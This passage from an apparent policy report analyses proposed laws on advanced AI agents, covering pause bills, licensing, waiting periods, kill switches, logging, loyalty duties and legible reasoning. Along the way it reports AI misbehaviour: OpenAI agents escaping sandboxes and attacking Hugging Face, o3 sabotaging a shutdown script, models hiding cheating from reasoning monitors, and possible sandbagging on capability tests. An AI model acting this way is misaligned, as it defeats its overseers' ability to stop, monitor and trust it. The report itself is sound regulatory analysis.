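The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune these systems (fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model), or deploy any not already released. The pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had set safety rules. Advanced systems would then need federal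 approval, in effect a licence, before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

A threshold of 10^25 operations covers a lot of ordinary software. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. Under the reported terms, a business that fine-tuned its own copy to sort invoices would break the law, even if the model had no tools for taking actions.

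The same terms would stop developers from repairing released models through further training. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI began rewarding its models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. An exemption for repairs would solve this but give developers a reason to describe other training as repair.

The pause would also last only as long as it took to hire people and write rules, which gives the president a lot of influence over it. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or, if they disliked the law, end it soon by filling the posts quickly and having the department adopt weak rules.

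The sponsors narrowed the definition of superintelligence before they introduced the bills. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The later announcement, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the AI to exceed human performance across most domains. A model that translated, programmed and summarised contracts as well as a typical professional might have met the early definition, but it would meet the later one only if it also beat people at most other mental work. A court would still have to decide whether "human" means an average adult or the best specialist.

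A system also counts as superintelligent if it is capable enough to destroy or disempower humanity. This part of the definition is closer to the danger Cohen describes, but it has the same testing problem.

Other lawmakers have tried to define the danger through self-modification. Part of the definition in S. 2938, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, covers AI that could let software change its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control. An engineer can look for something like this, for example by checking whether an agent can edit the code that contains its spending limit. But the bill covers a "potential" ability, and almost any coding agent could potentially edit its own software.

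The department would monitor advanced systems throughout their life cycles and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but a system that met that definition might be able to prevent its own destruction. The bill's restrictions on systems that could help create superintelligence would apply earlier, so they would do more good if they worked.

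People who recklessly broke certain provisions of the bill could face fines and up to 20 years in prison, and others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and cancels its charter.

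Prison terms make sense for harms too large for any company to pay for, because they threaten the people who make the decisions. They would deter those people only to the extent that prosecutors could prove an offence. Prosecutors could use computing records to show that a company had broken the pause by continuing to train a model above the threshold. A breach of the permanent ban would be harder to prove, because they would have to show that someone was reckless about crossing a limit that no test can identify.

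ITIF (2026), a technology think tank in Washington, opposes the Act because more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. The pause would leave released systems on the market, so the public would lose only future improvements. That loss could still be large if the pause lasted for years.

Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He wants to prevent authoritarian states from building AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes it can be built safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that the worry about authoritarian states seems to assume that the United States would pause while China carried on. He asks whether Amodei would support a pause that included everyone. The Act would make international agreements a goal of American policy, but its pause would start without them, so Amodei's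 worry about authoritarian states does apply to this bill.

### Powers to block a particular model

Anthropic prefers to let developers keep working and give the government power to stop individual models. Its June 2026 framework, summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An agent from a twelve-person firm would fall outside it, even if the agent ran online shops day and night.

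Covered developers would have to test their models, publish the findings, hire at least one independent evaluator and protect their systems from theft. The government could "block or deter" the deployment of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm. The framework lists four sources of such harm: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Penalties would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

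According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, developers would also publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. Amodei compares the scheme to the Federal Aviation Administration's inspection of aircraft. The comparison suits the required tests better than the power to block a model, because an aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new type is safe before the FAA certifies it, while a model could go on sale unless the regulator blocked it.

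In October Anthropic circulated a draft bill that proposed a narrower power. The draft, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, would let the government block a release only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a developer's loss of control over a model or its agents.

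An evaluator registered with the Department of Commerce would periodically examine the developer and its models. The developer could pay the evaluator as long as the payment didn't affect the evaluator's independence. An evaluator who thought one of the listed events might be about to happen would have 72 hours to tell the department. The department would then take its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other federal agency could order a developer to stop.

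Anthropic says the draft represents its June framework, but the reported terms are weaker. The draft's list of dangers omits the automation of AI research, and where the framework refers to a "significant risk", the draft refers to an event that may be about to happen. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, says the draft would also override some state laws. He argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) that it attempted none of the measures Amodei later proposed in his November essay. This is slightly overstated, since the draft and the essay both include outside evaluation, but Bullock is right that the draft would give the government much less power to stop a dangerous model.

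Requiring a judge's approval protects developers from officials who might block a model for political reasons, but it takes time. The attack on Hugging Face began three days after OpenAI's agents started leaving one another messages. An evaluator who noticed the first message could have taken the full 72 hours to report it, until the day of the attack. Even then, the judge could only have stopped a release, and OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the attack. Stopping an agent that is already causing harm requires a separate emergency power.

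### Who has to prove that a model is safe

Evidence about a powerful agent will often be inconclusive, partly because models can detect when they're being tested. When the evidence is inconclusive, the decision goes against whoever has the burden of proof.

| Proposal | What triggers it | Who decides | What the developer must do | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | A long-term planning agent above a limit on capability or resources | The legislature defines the class; a regulator sets the limit | Not build it; report on relevant resources | The ban continues |
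| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, after the pause | 10^25 operations, adjusted yearly | The new department | Get approval before deployment | The developer can't deploy |
| Anthropic's June framework | 10^25 operations and a large developer | A government agency | Test, publish, hire an evaluator | The developer can deploy unless the agency acts |
| Anthropic's October draft | A risk of more than 50 people killed or injured, or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge | Accept periodic evaluation | The developer can release |

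Suppose an agency knows that one of 20 new models is dangerous but can't tell which. It will hold back all 20 if developers must prove their models safe, and let all 20 go on sale if the government must prove a model dangerous. If each of the 19 safe models would be worth $5 billion to the public, holding back all 20 would cost $95 billion, which would be worthwhile only if the dangerous model would do more harm than that. Most defective products do far less, but Amodei fears an attack by a swarm of agents that he thinks could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

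This is a reason to put the burden on the government for limited harms and on the developer for catastrophic ones. Anthropic's October draft covers only severe harms, yet it leaves the burden on the government. Its supporters could answer that officials make mistakes too, and that wrongly blocking an American model helps foreign competitors. That answer is weaker for a short delay, which harms the public much less than losing a model permanently.

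A licence puts the burden of proof on the developer, but the regulator still has to decide what evidence is enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that judging models case by case will fail because nobody can reliably predict how dangerous a model will be. Common Dreams reports that they worry companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. If they're right, a regulator would have to either refuse almost every powerful agent, which amounts to a ban, or approve some on weak evidence.

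Their argument applies less well to an agent whose design limits the damage it can do. An official could approve the clinics' narrow purchasing agent without predicting everything the model might try, as long as the ordering tool, the isolated machine and the separate credential worked. Licensing could therefore give developers a commercial reason to tighten their agents' permissions, because they would have to prove that the agents were safe, and it's easier to prove that a limit works than that a model will behave well without one. However, Executive Order 14409, one of President Trump's orders on AI, rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard.

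### A wait before a model helps build its successor

In his November essay, Amodei proposed a waiting period before a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" could help improve future frontier models. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend it substantially, according to the passage quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei meant the wait to draw a line between what companies already do, such as using AI to filter training data and make their chips work more efficiently, and what a model might one day do, which is build its own successor with no human involvement.

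How much a waiting period slows a developer depends on what its researchers do during the wait. Suppose the law imposes a 90-day wait, and the researchers need 120 days to develop a successor with the new model's help.

If all work on the successor stops during the wait, the cycle takes 90 + 120 = 210 days, which is 75 percent longer.

Suppose instead that the researchers keep using the previous model during the wait and work 80 percent as fast as they would with the new one. In those 90 days, they do work that would have taken 72 days with the new model. The remaining work takes 48 days, so the cycle lasts 90 + 48 = 138 days, only 15 percent longer than the 120 days it would take without a wait. If r is their speed with the previous model as a fraction of their speed with the new one, the wait adds 90 × (1 − r) days, provided they don't finish the work before the wait ends.

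The second assumption is closer to what Amodei proposed, because his rule would restrict only the new model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If researchers with no AI worked half as fast as those with the newest model, r would be 0.5 and the wait would add 45 days. Researchers with the previous model should work faster than those with none, so the delay should be shorter.

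A waiting period delays development less if research continues during it, and the difference grows with each generation. Häggström assumes that Anthropic could lose the ability to stop its AI after six more generations, and he considers even that optimistic. Over six generations, a 90-day wait per generation would add 540 days if all work stopped, but only 108 if researchers worked at 80 percent of their usual speed during the waits.

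Gould and Bostock (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a more detailed model from the AI Futures Project. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because research would continue with the best model already in use. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The exact delay depends on uncertain forecasts about how AI will speed up research, but the simpler calculation also suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would add far less time than Amodei described.

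The wait would have a larger effect if progress became much faster. Suppose a new model could help researchers finish its successor in 30 days, while the previous model let them work only 30 percent as fast. During a 90-day wait, they would do 27 days' worth of the work, then finish in three more days with the new model. The cycle would take 93 days instead of 30. Amodei's comparison of the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor, fits this case well.

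Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, objects that the industry could still get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement, and that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic mostly supports him unless each new model is far more useful than the last. An agency could extend the waiting period, but it would have to notice the acceleration in time.

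Developers could also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. Suppose the law applied only to a model that scored at least 10 percent higher than its predecessor on some test. Five improvements of 9 percent each would raise the score by 54 percent without triggering a wait. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

The rule would also have to define which work counts as improving a future model. Suppose an agent speeds up software that a company uses both for safety tests and for training. A strict rule would forbid this and delay some safety work, while a loose one would let the company label almost anything as safety research.

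A waiting period helps only if someone uses it to look for problems. OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, but missed them or failed to act on them. A law could require specific tests during the waiting period and extend it automatically if the developer hasn't finished them.

### Thresholds tied to progress on safety

Amodei's fifth principle would replace a fixed number of days with a condition. The government could block a model's training or deployment if its capabilities passed set thresholds without matching progress in safeguards, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic's October draft applied only to releases. Amodei's principle is broader and could have covered the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

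Suppose the threshold is an agent's ability to complete half of a set of week-long engineering tasks. Before training a more capable agent, the developer must show that its monitoring software catches 99 percent of the escapes that testers stage. If it catches only 90 percent, the developer must wait until the software improves. The developer would have a commercial reason to hire people to work on monitoring, because better monitoring would let it build its next agent sooner.

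Anthropic's safety policy once tied stronger models to stronger safeguards in a similar way, and the company later loosened it. A company couldn't rewrite a law by itself, but it could lobby the regulator to lower the standard when an important model was about to miss it. The regulator would also need to test models during training, because testing only at the end would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous model.

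Capability thresholds have an advantage over compute thresholds because training compute becomes a worse guide to ability as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, an agent that takes 10^25 operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in two years, far below the thresholds in the Act and in Anthropic's framework. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants to review its criteria at least once a year and eventually base them on capabilities.

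A model could stay below a capability threshold by underperforming on the test, but it can't change how much compute its developer used to train it. A law could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must test their models, and capability thresholds to decide which models need stronger safeguards. A model that underperformed would still escape the stronger safeguards, but its developer would have to keep testing it and report the results.

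## Features that agents can be required to have

A legislature can require agents to have particular controls instead of banning powerful agents or licensing them one at a time. Businesses could go on using the agents, and an inspector would know what to look for. However, a developer might install a control that fits the legal description but rarely prevents harm.

| Feature | Main legal text | Status in early December 2026 |
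|---|---|---|
| Human approval | EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law; applies to high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Human approval of purchases | EU Digital Fairness Act, Article 26 | Proposal by the European Commission |
| Shutdown | Bipartisan "kill switch" bill | Introduced in the US House in July 2026 |
| Records | EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law; same dates as Article 14 |
| Loyalty to the user | AI AGENT Act | Discussion draft by a US senator, June 2026 |
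| Legible reasoning | No specific duty in the EU AI Act | Idea for a future law |

### Human approval

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. A business that uses the system must assign oversight to someone with the training and authority to do it.

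Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action, so a hiring agent that rejected 300 applicants overnight might comply, as long as a recruiter could understand the rejections and reverse them. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would regulate approval more closely, but only for software that makes contracts for consumers. As William Fry describes Article 26 of the proposal, a consumer using such an agent for the first time would have to choose one of three settings:

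- The agent asks for confirmation of every contract.
- The agent asks only about contracts that meet criteria the consumer has set, such as a price limit.
- The agent never asks.

The consumer could change the setting at any time. The Czech trade press article *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, from CIOtrends, adds that the company would have to confirm the choice in a durable form. Before asking for approval, the agent would have to show basic information such as the price and the seller's identity. The law firm Bristows, which CIOtrends cites, thinks the rule could also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed instructions, because the definition doesn't depend on whether the software is AI. Financial services would be exempt.

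To comply reliably, a developer would have to build the consumer's choice into the software that completes purchases, not just into the prompt.

Breaking Article 26 would count as an unfair commercial practice in itself, and the Commission could fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Jones Day's *European Commission Proposes Digital Fairness Act To Update EU Consumer Protection Law* (2026) explains that the Commission could impose these fines only for infringements that harm consumers in at least two-thirds of member states, containing two-thirds of the EU's population. National authorities would handle smaller cases. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, which the blog describes as short for such a widespread redesign.

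Approval prevents mistakes only if people review a machine's proposals well. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced 45 percent.

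A reviewer who performs that badly can cost more than she saves. For the medical supplier, full review costs $20,000 a month, and each error caught saves $700, counting everyone's losses. Full review is therefore better than no review only if it catches at least 29 of the 100 errors. The 70 percent catch rate assumed earlier is well above that threshold. At 20 percent, the total cost to everyone is $78,000 a month, compared with $72,000 with no review.

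Ben Green, a researcher who studies government algorithms, examined 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable. He wants agencies to show that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Airports already collect such evidence by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags and recording whether the screener notices. A law could likewise require the supplier to plant 50 false debts among its accounts each month and report how many its reviewers caught.

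Regular users of agents often stop approving individual steps. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it run without approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had probably switched from approving each step to watching the work. Anthropic argues that requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the agent, but its usage figures and the mammogram study are both evidence against requiring constant approval.

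In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study funded by Microsoft, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain why the problem is likely to grow. Regulation usually relies on the responsible person knowing the risks and being able to control them. With an agent, the user sets the goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, so the user may not know the risks or be able to control them. Reed and colleagues expect businesses to prevent rubber-stamping through staff training and better procedures. Training probably helps, but when suggestions were wrong, even the most experienced radiologists accepted them or made some other mistake more than half the time.

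Article 26 would also make some agents ask for approval more often than their users wanted. Whatever setting the consumer had chosen, the agent would have to ask for confirmation if there was any payment for proposing the contract or any other conflict of interest. Suppose a household agent makes 30 purchases a month, four of them above the consumer's limit of €50. The agent asks four times if the consumer pays for it through a subscription, but 30 times if every seller pays the provider a commission, which makes the consumer less likely to read each request.

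The provider could avoid most of those requests by giving up commissions, which might help consumers more than the requests would. But Bristows says it is unclear whether a commission paid only after a completed sale counts as a payment for proposing a contract. William Fry says it is also unclear whether a shop's own assistant always has a conflict of interest when it recommends the shop's products. If so, the assistant could never buy from the shop without asking.

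### Shutdown

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, a week after Hugging Face disclosed an attack by OpenAI's agents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch for the most powerful frontier models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control.

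A company without a working switch could owe up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed an order could owe up to $20 million a day. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered. The agency could update the law's scope as models changed, but Congress would vote on the bill without knowing whether it covered, for example, a model that a company used only internally.

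Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, supports the bill because no existing law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Export controls can also take a model off the market. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to bar foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, after Amazon researchers found a way around one model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

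If a company can only stop a model everywhere at once, officials may hesitate to order a shutdown, because every hospital and business using the model would lose it. A better rule would require companies to be able to halt a single customer's agents, or turn off one tool for all agents. The bill's power to "limit" a model would be more useful if developers had to build these narrower controls in advance.

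Financial regulators have experience with such rules. Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Firms must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, a firm might have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

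The American firm Knight Capital showed in August 2012 how much damage software can do while people work out what to stop. A faulty update made its trading system send more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight took 45 minutes to stop the system and lost more than $460 million. Its staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working properly. Before the market opened, the system had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning an error, but nobody acted on them. Knight could presumably have disconnected its servers at any time, but it had no procedure that told staff when to do so.

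An AI agent may also interfere with its own off switch. In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that a script might shut down their computer before they finished. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100. The experiment was artificial, and the model may only have been trying to finish the problems. But since telling the model to accept shutdown didn't work reliably, the result is a good reason for a law to require a switch that the agent can't reach.

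Stopping an agent midway can also do harm. If someone halts the clinics' agent after it has cancelled the contract with their old supplier but before it has signed one with a new supplier, the clinics have no supplier. Feng and colleagues list the choices a developer has to make, such as whether the agent aborts immediately or finishes its current step, and how people can undo what it has just done. A shutdown rule could require the software around the model to keep a list of unfinished tasks, so that whoever stopped the agent could complete or cancel them.

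A kill switch would have done little during the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI noticed the attack too late. It would be even less useful for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can stop only the copies running on its own computers.

### Records

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor the system after it goes on sale. Other articles require the provider and the business using the system to keep any records they control for at least six months.

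The duty to record events affects how engineers build an agent because they have to decide early which events to record. Article 12 gives a detailed list only for remote biometric identification, where the records must include the period of each use and the people who verified the results. For a hiring agent, it doesn't specify whether the record must include each tool the agent used or only its final ranking. If an applicant complained about a rejection, a record with only the ranking would confirm that the agent had rejected her but wouldn't help her find out why. Technical standards could specify what the record must include.

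Six months may also be too short. An applicant who learned after nine months that the agent had marked down everyone from her university might find that the company had lawfully deleted the evidence. Storing records for longer would cost little, but it would give people more time to steal or misuse every other applicant's personal data.

The best evidence for requiring records comes from the Hugging Face investigation. Without the agents' transcripts and messages, METR's researchers would have seen a break-in but could only have guessed at its purpose. Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't explicitly require a copy of the records that the agent can't change, though the Act separately requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter them.

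Records help people find and repair a mistake, but usually after it has harmed someone. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event becomes ineffective for managing risk when agents act autonomously. This is true of severe, sudden harm, but less so of an agent that makes the same small mistake every day, because people can use a record of earlier errors to prevent later ones.

### Loyalty to the user

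On June 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act to invite comments before a bill is introduced. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, calls it the first federal draft law on the power of AI agents. The draft covers agents that deal with a large online platform on a user's behalf, provided the user's authorisation is express, documented, limited and revocable.

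Providers would have to register these agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. An agent would have to protect its user's data and keep real-time records that the user could see. It couldn't benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. It also couldn't pass its authority to another agent without the user's permission, which the user could withdraw.

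The limit on passing authority is the easiest of these duties to build into software, since the system that issues credentials can refuse to give one to a second agent. It also deals with the danger, mentioned by Reed and colleagues, of an agent recruiting untrustworthy helpers. Loyalty is much harder to build in. A user who asks for "a good cheap kettle" hasn't said how much quality she would give up to save $10, so a developer can't always specify what a loyal agent would choose.

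Goodman says that keeping agents faithful, and checking that they are, is a very hard technical problem. She lists several things the Act would need that don't exist yet, including agents that can understand their user's particular interests and users who can understand their agent's behaviour. She thinks this is probably why Warner published only a discussion draft.

The European proposal avoids much of this difficulty by focusing on payments and other conflicts of interest. A regulator can examine contracts and bank records to find out whether a seller paid for a recommendation. But a regulator who relied on evidence of payment would miss an agent that favoured some sellers because of a mistake in its training. Warner's broader duty would cover that agent, but a breach would be harder to prove.

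Regulators could look for disloyalty by running the same shopping requests twice, once with a commission on offer and once without. If an agent chooses a certain seller in 300 of 1,000 requests without a commission and in 400 with one, the commission has probably changed its choices. Regulators wouldn't have to judge which product was best. The test would work only if the agent couldn't tell it was being tested.

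Warner's draft would use independent certifiers. Anyone suing the provider of a certified agent would have to overcome a presumption that the agent had met its duties. This gives providers a reason to get their agents certified, but it also makes careless certification dangerous, because it would protect a disloyal agent's provider in court.

Even a loyal agent cannot shop for its user at stores that block it, so the draft would require platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers to admit agents that users choose, on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. An Amazon customer could then send her own agent to shop there. If she used Amazon's assistant Alexa instead, Alexa would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's. Goodman warns that the EU has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Meta and Apple.

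Europe's proposed Digital Fairness Act would stop merchants from forcing consumers to use an agent, but it wouldn't require merchants to admit agents. Amazon has gone to court to keep a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity off its site. An appeals court lifted the temporary ban that Amazon had won, and William Fry reports that the court treated the user who directs the agent as the person who accesses Amazon's systems. Even an agent designed to be loyal to its user could buy what a merchant wants if the merchant manipulates it, for example with instructions hidden on a product page. William Fry notes that the proposal doesn't mention such manipulation.

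### Legible reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal a harmful plan before an agent carries it out. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had one model monitor another that was learning to program. The monitor caught 95 percent of instances of two common forms of cheating when it read the other model's reasoning, but 60 percent when it saw only the model's actions and output.

The same experiment showed how easily a developer could lose this advantage. When the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that the monitor flagged as cheating, the model went on cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning. Training a model to write more acceptable reasoning may therefore hide a problem that the developer would otherwise have seen.

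OpenAI hides a model's reasoning from the automated graders that score its work in training, so they can't directly reward the model for making its reasoning look good. This protection is incomplete, because training that rewards short or polished answers might still change how the model reasons. Despite this practice, OpenAI has reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, meaning its reasoning is less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

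Tomek Korbak and about 40 co-authors, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" in 2025. They worry that developers may switch to models that do most of their reasoning in numbers instead of words.

For now, how much to trust a model's written reasoning depends on the task. Reed and colleagues write that a model's explanation has no necessary connection with the truth, and 2025 research at Anthropic supports them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used hints that researchers had slipped into questions, it mentioned doing so only about 25 percent of the time. But a model can use a hint without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models struggled to evade a monitor when a task was too complex to complete without writing out their reasoning. Long, difficult plans are also the ones that worry people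 most, so legible reasoning is more useful for agents than the hint experiment suggests.

A legal duty to preserve legible reasoning could have these parts:

- Before releasing a model, the developer measures how often a monitor detects planted misbehaviour from the model's reasoning, and reports the result to a regulator.
- The developer doesn't let graders see the reasoning in training, and reports any accidental breach.
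- If the developer wants to replace written reasoning with a form that people can't read, it first shows that some other kind of monitoring works at least as well.
- The developer stores the reasoning of its agents for a fixed period, where the agents can't alter it.

Suppose a monitor detects 90 percent of planted misbehaviour in one model and 75 percent in its successor, so it misses 250 of every 1,000 attempts instead of 100. A law could require the developer to publish this result, or it could forbid a release if the detection rate fell by more than, say, five percentage points. Requiring publication is the safer place to start, because researchers don't yet agree on the best measure and a fixed limit would give developers a reason to choose tests that their models do well on.

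The duty shouldn't require developers to show all of this reasoning to customers. A company that had to display every word would want to remove anything rude, confusing or embarrassing, and training a model to avoid such text could make its reasoning less honest. Developers also worry that competitors would use the reasoning to train their own models. Developers could show customers a summary and give monitors and investigators the original.

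Preserving legible reasoning may also make an agent more expensive to run. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that a smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but needed more computing, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". A company that chose the more monitorable model on its own would have higher costs than its rivals, so there is a good case for a rule that applies to all frontier developers.

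### Existing duties and official guidance

Some businesses already have a legal duty to choose a more governable agent. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has required data protection "by design and by default" since 2018. An organisation must build privacy safeguards into its systems and, by default, use only the personal data it needs for each purpose. The medical supplier's agent needs payment records to chase unpaid bills, but giving it every patient's correspondence as well would probably break this rule, even if the agent never misused the letters.

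Regulators enforce this duty. In 2023 Ireland's data protection authority fined TikTok €345 million, partly because it made children's accounts public by default. The authority could act without waiting for a particular child to be harmed.

Article 25 has two limits as a rule for agents. It covers only personal data, so it doesn't apply when an agent orders too many gloves. It also binds the organisation that decides how to use the data, which is often the agent's buyer rather than its developer. Reed and colleagues warn that no single company in the supply chain has a complete picture of how an AI system works. A small supplier can refuse to connect the agent to its letters, but it can't add a log or a privacy setting that the developer left out.

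Even so, four national regulators said in November 2026 that organisations deploying agents are still responsible for their use and for complying with existing law (reported in Poultney, 2026). The Digital Fairness Act wouldn't replace these duties if it became law. Legal 500's *The EU Draft Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the GDPR and the AI Act would prevail wherever they conflicted with it.

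In January 2026, Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, released a voluntary framework specifically for AI agents. It advises businesses to limit an agent's access to tools and data, and to require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also recommends checking regularly whether human oversight still works. The AI Act does not explicitly require such checks for human approvals.

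The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Part of it covers how agents identify themselves and prove what their users have authorised. NIST can't force companies to adopt its standards, but a common standard for identifiers could be more useful than a law that let each developer invent its own.

China already requires one form of traceability. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. The labels include hidden data identifying the provider, stored in the file. They can help someone trace a fake photograph that an agent posted, but not a payment it made or a database it deleted.

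In their companion report to the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) combine these approaches into ten principles for agents, including least privilege, traceable identity, auditability, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight. They say engineers understand some principles much better than others, and that methods for multi-agent systems are among the least developed. A law requiring all ten at once would therefore include some duties that companies could meet now and others that nobody knows how to meet.

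### Which features to require first

Feng and colleagues propose that regulators begin with the features that do least to make a product pleasant to use. Many developers already let users see an agent's steps, because customers like it. Few tell users whether the agent's sandbox is still secure, so under this proposal regulators would address that first. The information shown to users could include the sandbox's age and any sign that the agent's activity had leaked out of it.

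Their principle makes good use of a regulator's limited time, because a law changes little if it requires what developers would sell anyway. But Feng and colleagues recognise that developers may drop even popular features for convenience, under market pressure, or after a trial shows that customers do more without them. A regulator could leave such features alone at first and act if developers began to remove them.

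Sandbox security is a difficult first choice because nobody can measure it reliably. A display for OpenAI's sandboxes might have rated them secure until the agents got out, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that poor measures could mislead users in this way. They also recommend testing interface rules on real users before relying on them, since earlier rules about online consent sometimes backfired.

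The better candidates for requirements are features that customers have little reason to pay for but engineers already know how to build. Examples include a separate credential for each agent and a log that the agent can't change. A list of unfinished tasks would let people stop what an agent had started on other companies' computers. Disclosing commissions requires no new technology. Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that developers lacked strong enough incentives to use them.

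## Checking compliance through disclosure, audits and outside evaluators

A law that requires separate credentials or tamper-proof logs gives developers an incentive to build them only if someone can find out who hasn't. Examining the finished agent often isn't enough to tell.

### What an inspector would need to see

Suppose a law requires the clinics' purchasing agent to have a $5,000 spending limit in code. An inspector asks the agent to place a $6,000 order 100 times, and no order goes through. She can't tell whether the ordering tool blocked the orders or the model followed an instruction in its prompt. A limit in the prompt that failed once in 1,000 attempts would pass her test about 90 percent of the time. She has to read the tool's code and settings to find out.

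| Design rule | What the inspector needs | What a test of the finished agent shows |
|---|---|---|
| A spending limit in code | The tool's code and permissions | That no order went through, but not what stopped it |
| A log that the agent can't change | The permissions of every account that can write to the log | A weakness, if the agent happens to use it during the test |
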